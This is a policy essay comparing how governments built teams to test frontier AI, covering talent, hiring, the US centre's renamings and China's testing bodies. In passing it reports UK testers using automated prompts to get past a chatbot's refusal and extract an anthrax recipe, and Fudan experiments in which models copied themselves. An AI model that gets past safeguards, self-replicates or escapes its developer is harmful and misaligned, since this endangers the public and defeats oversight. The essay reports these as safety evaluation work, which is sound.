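DeepMind started in London in 2010, stayed there after Google bought it in 2014, and became the most influential British AI company, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow*. It brought researchers to London from around the world years before any government wanted to test their work. Oxford and Cambridge, each about an hour away by train, also had strong machine-learning groups. By mid-2023 the area had several small organisations that worked on AI's dangers, including GovAI, a research centre that began in Oxford, and Apollo Research, a London start-up that tests whether models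 deceive people.

The San Francisco Bay Area has a far larger pool of machine-learning researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google's is about an hour south. Across the bay, Berkeley has METR, which tests how well models can act on their own, and Redwood Research, which works on controlling models that might not be trustworthy.

*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the Berlin think tank Interface, compares cities and countries using the public career profiles of 1.6 million people. Interface used a language model to sort the profiles by how closely each person worked with AI. The top category covers people who develop, apply or study deep learning, the method behind current AI. San Francisco has 3.34 of them per 1,000 inhabitants, Seattle 2.81 and Amsterdam 2.46. Germany has over 17,000 and is catching up with Britain.

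These figures are rough. In a check on 100 profiles, the language model agreed with human classification 80 per cent of the time. The data barely cover China, and the top category includes engineers who teach cars to recognise pedestrians, few of whom have worked on a frontier model. Science Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out* (2026) reports that, in the same data, the number of AI researchers and engineers rose by 65 per cent in Germany and 117 per cent in Italy in one year. Neither country could have trained or attracted people that fast, so some of the growth is probably existing engineers changing their job titles.

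### Where the testers came from

The careers of UK AISI's senior researchers mostly fit the local explanation. Geoffrey Irving, later its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI but was at Google DeepMind in London when the institute recruited him. Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield, who became research directors, came from Oxford. CEPA, a Washington think tank, credits the hires from DeepMind with helping win AI companies' trust.

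The first recruits to Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce fit the local-pool explanation less well. In September 2023 the taskforce named five organisations where its researchers had worked. Two were companies, Microsoft and DeepMind, and three were Bay Area research groups: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. The taskforce also relied on outside partners. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists nine of them, of which seven were American and two, the AI companies Faculty and Advai, were British.

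Some of the institute's staff moved to London for the job. Xander Davies, the American who leads its red team, chose it over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard, according to The Star. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes the staff as experts "drawn from around the world". There is no public breakdown of their previous employers or countries, so outsiders cannot calculate how many the institute hired locally.

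Even less is known about CAISI's staff, apart from its leaders. Its first head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, came from the Bay Area's pool. He took his doctorate at Berkeley, ran a team at OpenAI and launched the testing project that became METR, according to the US Department of Commerce. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead the centre. While Burns was completing the paperwork, officials picked Chris Fall instead, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, as The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports. A shortage of talent can't explain that decision, because the government had already found a frontier researcher willing to take the job.

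### Why evaluators are scarcer than engineers

Germany has 17,000 AI researchers and engineers, far more than it would need to fill 100 testing jobs. But few of them could do the work without further training, because an evaluator needs to understand both the model and the danger being tested for.

A New York Times story that The Star republished describes how four of UK AISI's experts tried to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. A good engineer could write that algorithm but would need a microbiologist, who probably couldn't write it, to judge whether the recipe would work. If the recipe was wrong, the testers would have broken the safeguards without showing that the model could help a terrorist.

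Cyber tests need someone who knows how attackers move through a network and can also build software that lets a model try it. Persuasion tests need people who can design experiments on human subjects, which is one reason to have Summerfield, who studies human learning and decision-making, in a machine-learning institute.

Job advertisements show the same mixture. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the American government, reports that the US centre wanted AI engineers, cyber and biosecurity experts and structural biologists. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for a senior software engineer to work on chemical and biological risks, and for an engineering lead for its human influence team.

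A government can pair an engineer with a biologist instead of looking for one person who is both, but someone still has to turn the biologist's worry into a test that a computer can run thousands of times. In 2023 hardly anyone had done that. One of the few was Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's Codex, an early model for writing code. The taskforce got her help through its partnership with Trail of Bits, an American security firm. This scarcity favoured governments near the few organisations where people had learned the work, most of them in the Bay Area.

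### Cities with talent but little public testing

Local talent is not enough to give a government a strong testing team. Toronto had the talent but was not one of the first places with such a team. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and his students at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, an image-recognition system so much better than its rivals that it turned the field towards deep learning. One of those students, Ilya Sutskever, became OpenAI's chief scientist. Canada trained some of the most important people in frontier AI, but much of their later work strengthened American companies.

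Universities elsewhere also lose researchers to industry. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* follows 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades and finds that industry attracts a growing share of the younger and foreign-born ones. Those who move to companies publish less. A city with a famous department but no frontier developer may therefore have many students but few people who have worked on the newest models.

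Yoshua Bengio, Montreal's best-known researcher, stayed in the city but has done much of his AI safety work with the British government. He joined the British taskforce's advisory board in 2023, about a year before Canada opened its own AI safety institute, and he chairs the international scientific report on AI risks, for which UK AISI provides the secretariat.

According to Interface, Paris has dozens of AI laboratories and hundreds of AI start-ups. France is now losing researchers, and the number of visas it issued to salaried workers, including those in technology, fell by 15.9 per cent in 2025. This decline is too recent to explain why the French institute took almost two years to publish its first tests.

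Switzerland and Israel suggest that local talent is not decisive. Google has a large research office in Zurich, and OpenAI and Anthropic have opened offices there too. Switzerland has 3.25 AI professionals of all kinds per 1,000 people, slightly more than Israel's 3.10, but it is not on CEPA's list of countries with safety institutes. Israel is on the list because it set up an institute after the international network began in 2024, and Interface ranks it seventh in the world for deep-learning specialists. Yet Israel has little publicly known testing of frontier AI, even though Tel Aviv has the engineers and security experts that the work requires.

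These cities have engineers but few evaluators. That shortage is weak support for the talent explanation, because people usually become evaluators once someone employs them to test models. London had few evaluators in early 2023, and most of these other cities still have no large public employer for such work.

The United States has the largest pool of machine-learning researchers, but ABC News calls its government AI centre, CAISI, "tiny". According to NIST, CAISI has an office in downtown San Francisco, so the distance of about 2,400 miles between Washington and the city is less of an obstacle than it could have been. CAISI requires staff to be US citizens and to work in person, which may matter more than the distance. Interface reports that two-thirds of the top AI researchers at American institutions are foreign-born. Some have since become citizens, but the citizenship rule must still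 exclude many of the people who work within a few miles of the San Francisco office. According to Transformer, the centre has the right expertise but lacks money, authority and influence.

California's government is even closer to the talent. In July 2026 it got its first two scientific advisers on frontier AI safety (Friedrich, 2026, *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety*). One is in its emergency services office and the other is in its technology department. Both posts are advisory, so even the state that hosts most of the leading developers has barely begun to hire local researchers.

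### Hiring from further away

In May 2024, when it had just over 30 technical staff, Britain's AI Security Institute announced that it would open an office in San Francisco to recruit from the Bay Area and work closely with American testers. It planned to open the office that summer with a technical team under a research director, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute to set up in San Francisco*.

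The AI Security Institute's plan for a San Francisco office seems to have lapsed. The vacancies it listed in October 2026 were in London, and its careers page offers work in London and six other British cities but doesn't mention San Francisco. If the office still exists, it isn't recruiting publicly. The plan had obvious weaknesses, since an American hired there could earn far more at a nearby company and wouldn't have the British residence needed for the usual security clearances.

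Remote work is no easier to arrange. In one job advertisement, the AI Security Institute requires staff to live in Britain and spend at least three days a week in its London office. Outside advisers can work from abroad. The institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, has seven advisers, none with a post at a British university, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). They include professors in Montreal, Pittsburgh, Boston and New York. An adviser abroad can judge a research proposal without a security clearance or access to an unreleased model, but testing such a model usually requires more trust from its developer.

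Visas have worked better for Britain, because the institute can sponsor people of almost any nationality for technical jobs. American policy may now help as well, since in September 2025 the Trump administration added a $100,000 fee to the H-1B visa, the main route for skilled foreign workers. Interface found that, for the first time in years, more AI workers were moving from the United States to Europe than the other way. The fee can't have caused this shift, because Interface's data end in the month it was introduced. Most of these workers presumably moved for company jobs, but the government of the European country where they now live can hire them without asking them to emigrate.

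Fellowships can add people to the pool before a government needs them. GovAI runs programmes for people who want to work on AI policy and reports that former participants went to UK AISI, Google DeepMind and the US Senate in 2025. Secondments are quicker but bring in fewer people. In 2023 the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, temporarily joined the taskforce to design tests of models' social effects. Britain and Canada agreed in 2024 to create a route for secondments between their institutes. That could help Canada more than Britain, since a Canadian who spent a year in London would return with experience of a full evaluation.

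### How the institute changed London

London's pool of evaluators in 2026 is partly a result of UK AISI, so it is poor evidence of what Britain had when the institute began. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe an "organic ecosystem" that grew up around UK AISI and the Bletchley summit, including GovAI, Apollo Research and Faculty. They credit it with 12,500 jobs and put its value to Britain at over £1 billion a year.

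The institute deserves less credit than it gets for Britain's AI assurance firms, which check whether AI systems work as they should. A British government study of November 2024, only a year after the institute opened, counted 524 firms that offered some kind of AI assurance, but only 84 specialised in it. All three of the named organisations existed before the summit, and Faculty had been in business since 2014.

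The institute's influence on organisations like these is clearer from what they did afterwards. According to Milton (2026), in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Faculty worked on projects for the institute before Accenture, a consulting firm, bought Faculty for about $1 billion in January 2026. GovAI opened a new London office in 2025. The institute also releases its testing software, Inspect, for free, which makes it cheaper to start an evaluation firm. Milton expects former staff to support British start-ups, but he runs a company in Sheffield that would benefit from the government spending he recommends.

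Some of those staff have gone to California instead. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, is founding a company in San Francisco. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that the institute was his favourite job to date, but that he was leaving to move back to the Bay Area for family reasons. He and several colleagues have started Resolution, a non-profit in Berkeley that studies how to keep very capable AI systems safe. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes Resolution's first grant, which comes from a charitable funder and is nearly twice what UK AISI spends in a year. Some of Resolution's researchers will stay in London and work remotely. But the founders admit in *Resolution (fka Sequent)* that experienced researchers are scarce and that their own hiring may make the shortage worse.

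A minister in Ottawa or Paris who wants to know whether the local pool of researchers is large enough should compare it with London's in June 2023. London had DeepMind and good universities nearby, but the ministry responsible for AI employed one frontier researcher, and much of the testing expertise had to come from California.

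## What each explanation predicts

Someone in 2023 could have used the five explanations to guess which governments would learn to test frontier AI. For some governments, most of the explanations predict the same outcome, so the governments for which the predictions differ are more useful for judging which explanation is right.

The table gives rough predictions for five governments. "High" means that a government's own staff regularly test leading models before release, "medium" that they test some models, mostly after release, and "low" that the government relies on other people's results. The ratings are based only on conditions that don't depend on the testing body itself. A tiny testing budget, for example, is part of what needs explaining, so using it to make the predictions would be circular.

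| Explanation | United States | China | European Union | Britain | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders worried about catastrophe | Medium under Biden, who needed Congress for money; low under Trump | Unclear: leaders' priorities are hard to read | Medium: no single leader controls the money | High: a worried prime minister with a majority | Low: national plans stress wider use of AI |
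| Leverage over developers | High: hosts the leading companies | High over Chinese companies, low over American ones | High from 2026, but mostly after release | Low to medium: hosts Google DeepMind, has a smaller market | Low: hosts no frontier developer, has a tiny market |
| Money and hiring rules | High: rich, and can hire directly | Medium: ample money, but little is known about hiring | Low: rich, but hires slowly | Medium: rich, but specialists need exceptions to the rules | High: rich, and can hire through universities |
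| Security agencies | High | High | Low: the agencies belong to member states | High | Medium: capable but small |
| Local researchers | High | High | Medium: many engineers, few evaluators | High | Low to medium: good universities, small pool |

Private investors put $109.1 billion into AI in the United States in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. If a government's influence depended on the companies it hosted, the United States would have a large advantage over Britain, with about 24 times the private investment. Singapore has committed S$1 billion to AI over five years, 20 times the funding of the university centre that houses its institute, so it could have paid for more testing if it had wanted to. Some of these figures come from *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026).

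Only the leverage explanation predicts a strong result for the EU, and only the explanation based on money and hiring rules predicts one for Singapore. Britain is a problem mainly for the leverage explanation, because its government has less leverage over developers than the other three larger powers have. The United States is less useful for comparing the explanations, except after January 2025, when a change of president should have weakened testing if it depended on leaders' worries. Weak testing in China would count against the explanations based on leverage, security agencies and local talent, but China could be testing in secret.

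### Why comparing governments is difficult

Why countries govern AI so differently is still an open question, and the subject of a Cambridge research project, the Bennett School's *The politics of AI governance*. One obstacle to answering it is that there are few governments to compare. The international network of AI safety institutes had only ten initial members when it first met in November 2024, according to the think tank CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). If each of the five explanations is reduced to a yes or no for each government, there are 32 possible combinations, and ten governments can cover at most ten of them.

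Including more countries in the comparison mostly adds governments that can't test frontier AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August. Most had made more progress in setting up institutions than in technical evaluation. Fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements for limiting risks when models are deployed.

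Statistical tests can't show much with so few countries. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) used data from ten countries to study how a state's administrative capacity affects the visibility of AI risks. Its strictest test could use only the six countries where the outcome had changed over the period. In those six, risks became less visible as digital government improved. But the estimate was about twice its standard error, which barely meets the usual threshold for statistical significance, so one unusual country could have produced it.

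The favourable conditions also tend to occur together. Britain and the United States both have powerful intelligence agencies and many machine-learning researchers, and in 2023 both had leaders who worried about catastrophe. If the two governments with the best testing records share all three conditions, comparing them with everyone else can't separate their effects.

Governments copy one another, too. In 1889 Francis Galton, a British scientist, pointed out that societies that had taken a custom from the same source amounted to one observation. AI institutes have this problem. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* groups the British, American and Japanese bodies together because all three are technical government institutions with a safety mandate and no regulatory powers. Japan opened its institute in February 2024, three months after the other two (Iyer 2024, *From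 Safety to Innovation*). By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, ten other countries now have bodies like UK AISI, and many of them had British help.

*Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously* (Braun and Gilardi, 2006) distinguishes several ways one government's choices can affect another's, including learning, competition, coercion and symbolic imitation. A government that had learned from Britain's results would try to build a similar team, while one that wanted the prestige could copy only the name. If we counted institutes, both would look like successes. Counting tests is safer, although the count will omit classified ones.

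Finally, access and competence reinforce each other. Testers get better as they examine more models, and developers would rather give access to testers who can find real faults. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers the institute's help in developing technical standards for the industry, citing three years of testing and research with developers. The institute gained that experience through voluntary access, and it now gives developers a reason to keep working with the institute.

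By 2026 it is hard to tell whether the testers' competence or their access to models came first. But in June 2023, when Sunak announced that three companies had promised early access to their models, the department responsible still had only one frontier AI specialist. The testers' competence can't have been why the companies made that promise, though it may have helped the testers get the models afterward.

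### Mill's methods

John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843) described two methods that people still use to compare countries. In the method of difference, a researcher compares two cases that are alike in everything except one condition and the outcome, and concludes that this condition explains the different outcomes. In the method of agreement, the researcher compares cases that have the same outcome but share only one condition, and concludes that the shared condition is the cause.

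Britain and Canada suit the method of difference because both are rich parliamentary democracies with excellent AI researchers, and they share intelligence. Yet Britain tests unreleased models, while Canada has no confirmed access to any. Leadership may explain this, since in 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak took personal charge of the subject and Justin Trudeau did not. But Sunak also had a parliamentary majority, which Trudeau lacked, and Britain had Google DeepMind in its capital, so any of these differences could have mattered.

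Britain and the United States both test models before release, but the United States hosts most of the leading developers, while Britain hosts part of one company. Their testing budgets and systems of government also differ. Both have strong security agencies, which would be the cause under the method of agreement if they were the only relevant factor the countries shared, but both also have plenty of researchers. The two governments could also have gained access in different ways, the United States because companies feared it and Britain because companies found its testers useful.

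Mill himself thought that neither method worked for nations. Against the method of difference, he argued that two countries can't be alike in everything except their tariffs, because whatever led one of them to choose different tariffs is a further difference between them. Sunak's interest in AI raises the same problem, since it may have had something to do with London's researchers and Britain's position after Brexit. Mill objected to the method of agreement because social outcomes have many causes, so a condition absent in one country may still have mattered in another.

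In *Small N's and Big Conclusions*, the sociologist Lieberson lists four assumptions needed to use these methods on a few cases: causes always produce their effects, measurements contain no errors, the outcome has one cause, and causes don't interact. The last assumption is especially doubtful here, because a worried leader may achieve a lot in a city full of researchers and very little elsewhere.

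### Following events within one country

Researchers can also use process tracing, which means tracing the steps that led to an outcome in a single country and checking them against each explanation. According to Jason Seawright, the political scientists Alexander George and Andrew Bennett argued that almost all controlled comparisons "fail to achieve [their] strict requirements" and that methods like process tracing are easier to use.

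A "hoop test" can eliminate an explanation but not prove it. For example, a suspect who was in another city at the time of a murder didn't commit it, but being in the right city doesn't make him guilty. "Smoking gun" evidence strongly supports an explanation, but its absence doesn't rule the explanation out.

If Britain's security agencies were behind its testing team, the team should have begun as a security project. It began as a taskforce that the government announced in March 2023 in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its defence and foreign policy, which fits that prediction. But Computer Weekly's *UK taskforce set to drive generative AI safety and opportunities* reported in April that the taskforce would answer to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, and that its aims were to improve public services and keep Britain competitive. When the government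 appointed Ian Hogarth to lead it in June, Sunak mentioned growth, public services and safety but not national security.

The explanation barely passes the hoop test. The agencies probably strengthened a team that other people had started. A 2023 memo from GCHQ asking ministers for such a team would be strong evidence for the explanation, but it would be secret, so its absence from the public record means little.

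### Starting a testing team and keeping it

An explanation can be right about how testing began but wrong about why it continued. A prime minister can create a team in a summer by reassigning officials and money. Three years later, the team needs a regular budget, replacements for the people who have left, and developers who still give it access to their models. Britain's special hiring scheme came too late to explain how the institute got its first recruits, but without the scheme it might have struggled to replace them. Evidence about how testing began comes mostly from 2023, and evidence about why it continued comes mostly from what happened after the founders left office.

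An explanation may claim that a condition is necessary, meaning that no government can scrutinize frontier AI without it, or sufficient, meaning that every government that has it can. A single exception refutes either claim. Canada's case suggests that neither good researchers nor shared intelligence is sufficient. Both may still be necessary, or may work only in combination with something else, such as a large budget.

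Most of the explanations are more plausible in a weaker form, as conditions that make testing more likely. A single exception would not refute an explanation in this form, but many exceptions would count against it.

### Three questions that divide the explanations

The leverage and local talent explanations both predict that hosting frontier developers gives a government the capacity to test their models, because host states have power over the companies and researchers live near them. If the United States and China have less capacity than Britain, both explanations lose support, especially leverage, because Britain also has many researchers. If the two host states are clearly ahead of everyone else, worried leaders and flexible hiring look less important. Tests by the National Security Agency would be harder to interpret because they fit the security and leverage explanations equally well.

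The best test of whether goodwill or law secures access is to compare Britain with the EU, because neither hosts the main American developers and only the EU can fine them. If the EU AI Office gets models before release while Britain loses that access, this would support the market leverage explanation and weaken the idea that leaders' contacts or good testers are enough. Market leverage would look less important if companies kept lending models to Britain while giving the EU mostly documents. But the Commission's enforcement powers are so new that if the EU still lacks early access by December, that will be only weak evidence against market leverage. American access is a poor test of goodwill, since a company that cooperates voluntarily with the US government also knows what that government could do to it.

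Finally, if leaders' worries are needed to keep testing going, staff, budgets and access should shrink after a worried leader leaves. If they don't shrink, the leader may still have been needed to start the testing, but something else now sustains it. If they do shrink while the money, security agencies and researchers are all still there, none of those three is enough to sustain testing. An institute's survival is weaker evidence against this explanation if the new leader shares the old one's worries. Trump's return in January 2025 was a harder test because his administration disliked the word "safety".

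## Whether hosting developers produces the capacity to test them

The United States and China host nearly all the companies that build frontier AI. If hosting developers were enough to produce the capacity to test their models, these two governments would have the best testers in the world. The American record is easier to judge because a civilian centre there has tested models since 2024 and much of its history is public.

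### One American centre, three names

The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. It signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Later that year, it and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release and published reports on both.

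In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025) told its staff and partners that the centre would stay inside NIST and become the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. Explaining his thinking at an awards ceremony shortly before, Lutnick had said that companies want somewhere to have a model checked, and added, "we’re not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

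By October 2026 the centre had been renamed CAISSI, with "super intelligence" in its name because President Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence". Its duties, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are nearly the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". It leads unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and checks foreign models for backdoors.

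It also has to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This duty is in tension with testing, because a serious fault in an American model would give a European regulator a good reason to act, and the office that finds the fault is also supposed to discourage that action.

The centre kept its access to models after the change of government. It renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's priorities, and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes new partnerships with both the American and British testers. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements and gave no explanation, Transformer reported.

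The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. If it started counting with its first agreements, it averaged about two a month, slightly more than UK AISI did in its first year. But NIST includes tests of models already on sale and doesn't list all the evaluations. An automated run of a few days and a month of expert red teaming would each count as one evaluation, so the total doesn't measure how thorough the testing was.

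### Directors and staff

Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns after four days as director of America's AI safety agency, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later, and his departure was confirmed on 20 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November, ABC News reported that the agency still had no permanent head. Its acting director also runs NIST, whose other work includes atomic clocks and fire safety.

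These changes came at a bad time. In the six weeks before Fall left, the government took Anthropic's newest models off the market and asked OpenAI to limit a launch. The centre depends on voluntary agreements, so it needs someone who can call a developer and speak for the government. An acting head who also has a large agency to run has little time for that.

Paul Christiano was still in charge of AI safety in July, according to Transformer. ABC News mentions departures from the centre but gives no numbers.

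### The halt to public reports

On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order. The officials, who included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, were worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre would keep testing and share its results inside the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story.

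Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing research on frontier AI models. In his letter, he argued that open findings help other researchers and warn American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He accepted that the NSA should do classified work and wanted it and CAISI to work together.

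The halt was only partial, and on 17 July the centre published CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese open-weight model released a month earlier. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The model performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as well on cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

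The centre compares models on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves a task half the time would, with 400 more points, solve it about 91 per cent of the time. The centre also found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models. But NIST points out that anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

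UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) later in July. The centre also still issues guidance. In early December, NIST was inviting comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, and had published advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. ABC News therefore goes too far in reporting that the centre has stopped publishing its research. The clearest gap is in reports on American models, which the United States has a special advantage in testing.

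Outside partners also publish some of their joint work with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, developed it with the centre and tested about 30 frontier models on it. The models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67 per cent. They usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous.

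The government chose the subject, and Scale supplied much of the capacity to build the test. That arrangement is sensible for a small office, but the partnership, which began in February 2025, took 20 months to produce its first benchmark. Scale hopes to build more such tests for the government, so it has a commercial interest in the centre continuing to rely on contractors.

### Coordinated or sidelined

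The administration argues that testing is now a job for the whole government, with other agencies running the classified tests. On this view, the centre's small budget is a poor measure of American capacity, because most of the relevant experts work elsewhere.

Moving the centre's leaders closer to the president follows the same logic. In October, the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

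Some people told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Britain's experience suggests that closeness to political leaders isn't itself the problem, since Jade Leung advised the prime minister while she was UK AISI's chief technology officer. But UK AISI kept its own leadership and continued to publish tests of American models, so outsiders could compare at least some of its findings with what ministers did.

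Transformer bases its claim that the centre has been sidelined on events in June. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the government forced the model offline, and Fall was briefed on what it could do. But presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the decision, and the test results seem to have had little influence on it. Neither the developers nor other federal agencies have to act on the centre's findings.

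In its account of coordination, the administration also has to explain why so many people share responsibility for one small office. Around April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it, and the head of NIST is its acting director. In October, Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy. Some officials told the Wall Street Journal that the June order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

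The administration's unpublished testing framework could settle some of this. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finished it in August. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the White House then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The critics are probably right that the centre has lost influence. The administration could still be right that the government as a whole tests models well, but it has withheld the evidence that would show it.

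### Congress and the centre's budget

No law sets out the centre's duties, so a president can rename it, move its staff or close it. On 25 June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

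Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it, and a separate spending bill has to provide it each year. Even if Congress provided the full $120 million over six years, the total would equal only about a year and a half of UK AISI's current budget.

Obernolte himself called the sum insufficient. He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew the right amount. Transformer's sources say the reason was a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million for the centre. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The science committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported more money but didn't want to endanger the bill.

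Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had a more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for the centre, move the centre out of NIST and let it license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. Most Democrats opposed a provision that would override many state AI laws, and by July Transformer gave the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

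Outside experts mostly want a much larger centre. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set it up with secure computing. IFP's figure of $84 million falls within the annual range. OpenAI has also asked for a stronger centre, so opposition from developers can't fully explain the small budget.

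### Who tests frontier models in China

China's leading developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Companies need official approval before they offer generative AI services to the public, which gives the government a strong means of demanding tests before a launch. Much less is known about whether it tests for catastrophic dangers. Most of the published work comes from state-backed laboratories and universities.

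Shanghai AI Laboratory has done some of the most detailed testing. In July 2025 it published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which tested Chinese and foreign models for seven kinds of danger: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and collusion between AI agents. The laboratory had developed the underlying framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing.

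For each danger, the framework sets a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" that no model should cross. None of the models crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, but none did for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. For biological and chemical weapons, the laboratory couldn't rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line, and said a firm answer would need more detailed work.

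These were serious tests of the same dangers that worry British and American officials. But the cyber result is now old. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the American centre's cyber tests, and Opus 4.6 had completed half the steps of UK AISI's simulated attack on a company. Shanghai AI Laboratory also trains its own models, so it competes with the companies it tests.

University groups have published more alarming results. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two open-weight models the tools to operate a computer and told them to copy themselves. Meta's model made a working copy in 50 per cent of trials and Alibaba's in 90 per cent. The experiment shows that models could carry out the technical steps without help. It is weaker evidence that a model could escape from a developer,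 because the researchers gave the models access to their own weights, which a company would try to guard.

Standards bodies turn some of this research into guidance. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework, which isn't binding, covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs its own safety benchmark. In December 2024, an industry alliance linked to the academy persuaded 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, to sign safety commitments that covered red teaming.

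The China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents this work abroad, includes Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University as members. It is not known to have a large testing team of its own. Foreign officials can meet the association to discuss China's test results, but the people who ran the tests work for its members.

Chinese officials clearly know about this research. The TC260 framework includes the dangers that the laboratories study, and an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. It is much harder to show that officials use particular results. None of the publications described here records a case in which a test for severe risks delayed or changed a launch. Such cases may still exist, because the regulator and the security ministries might not announce them.

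### Access without testers

China's open-weight releases also reduce the advantage of hosting. The American centre finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 within 22 days of Z.ai publishing the model, without needing Beijing's help. The Chinese government's remaining advantage was the time before release, when it could have examined the model and asked for changes. The host's advantage lasts longer for closed American models such as Claude Mythos Preview, because outsiders may never get the weights.

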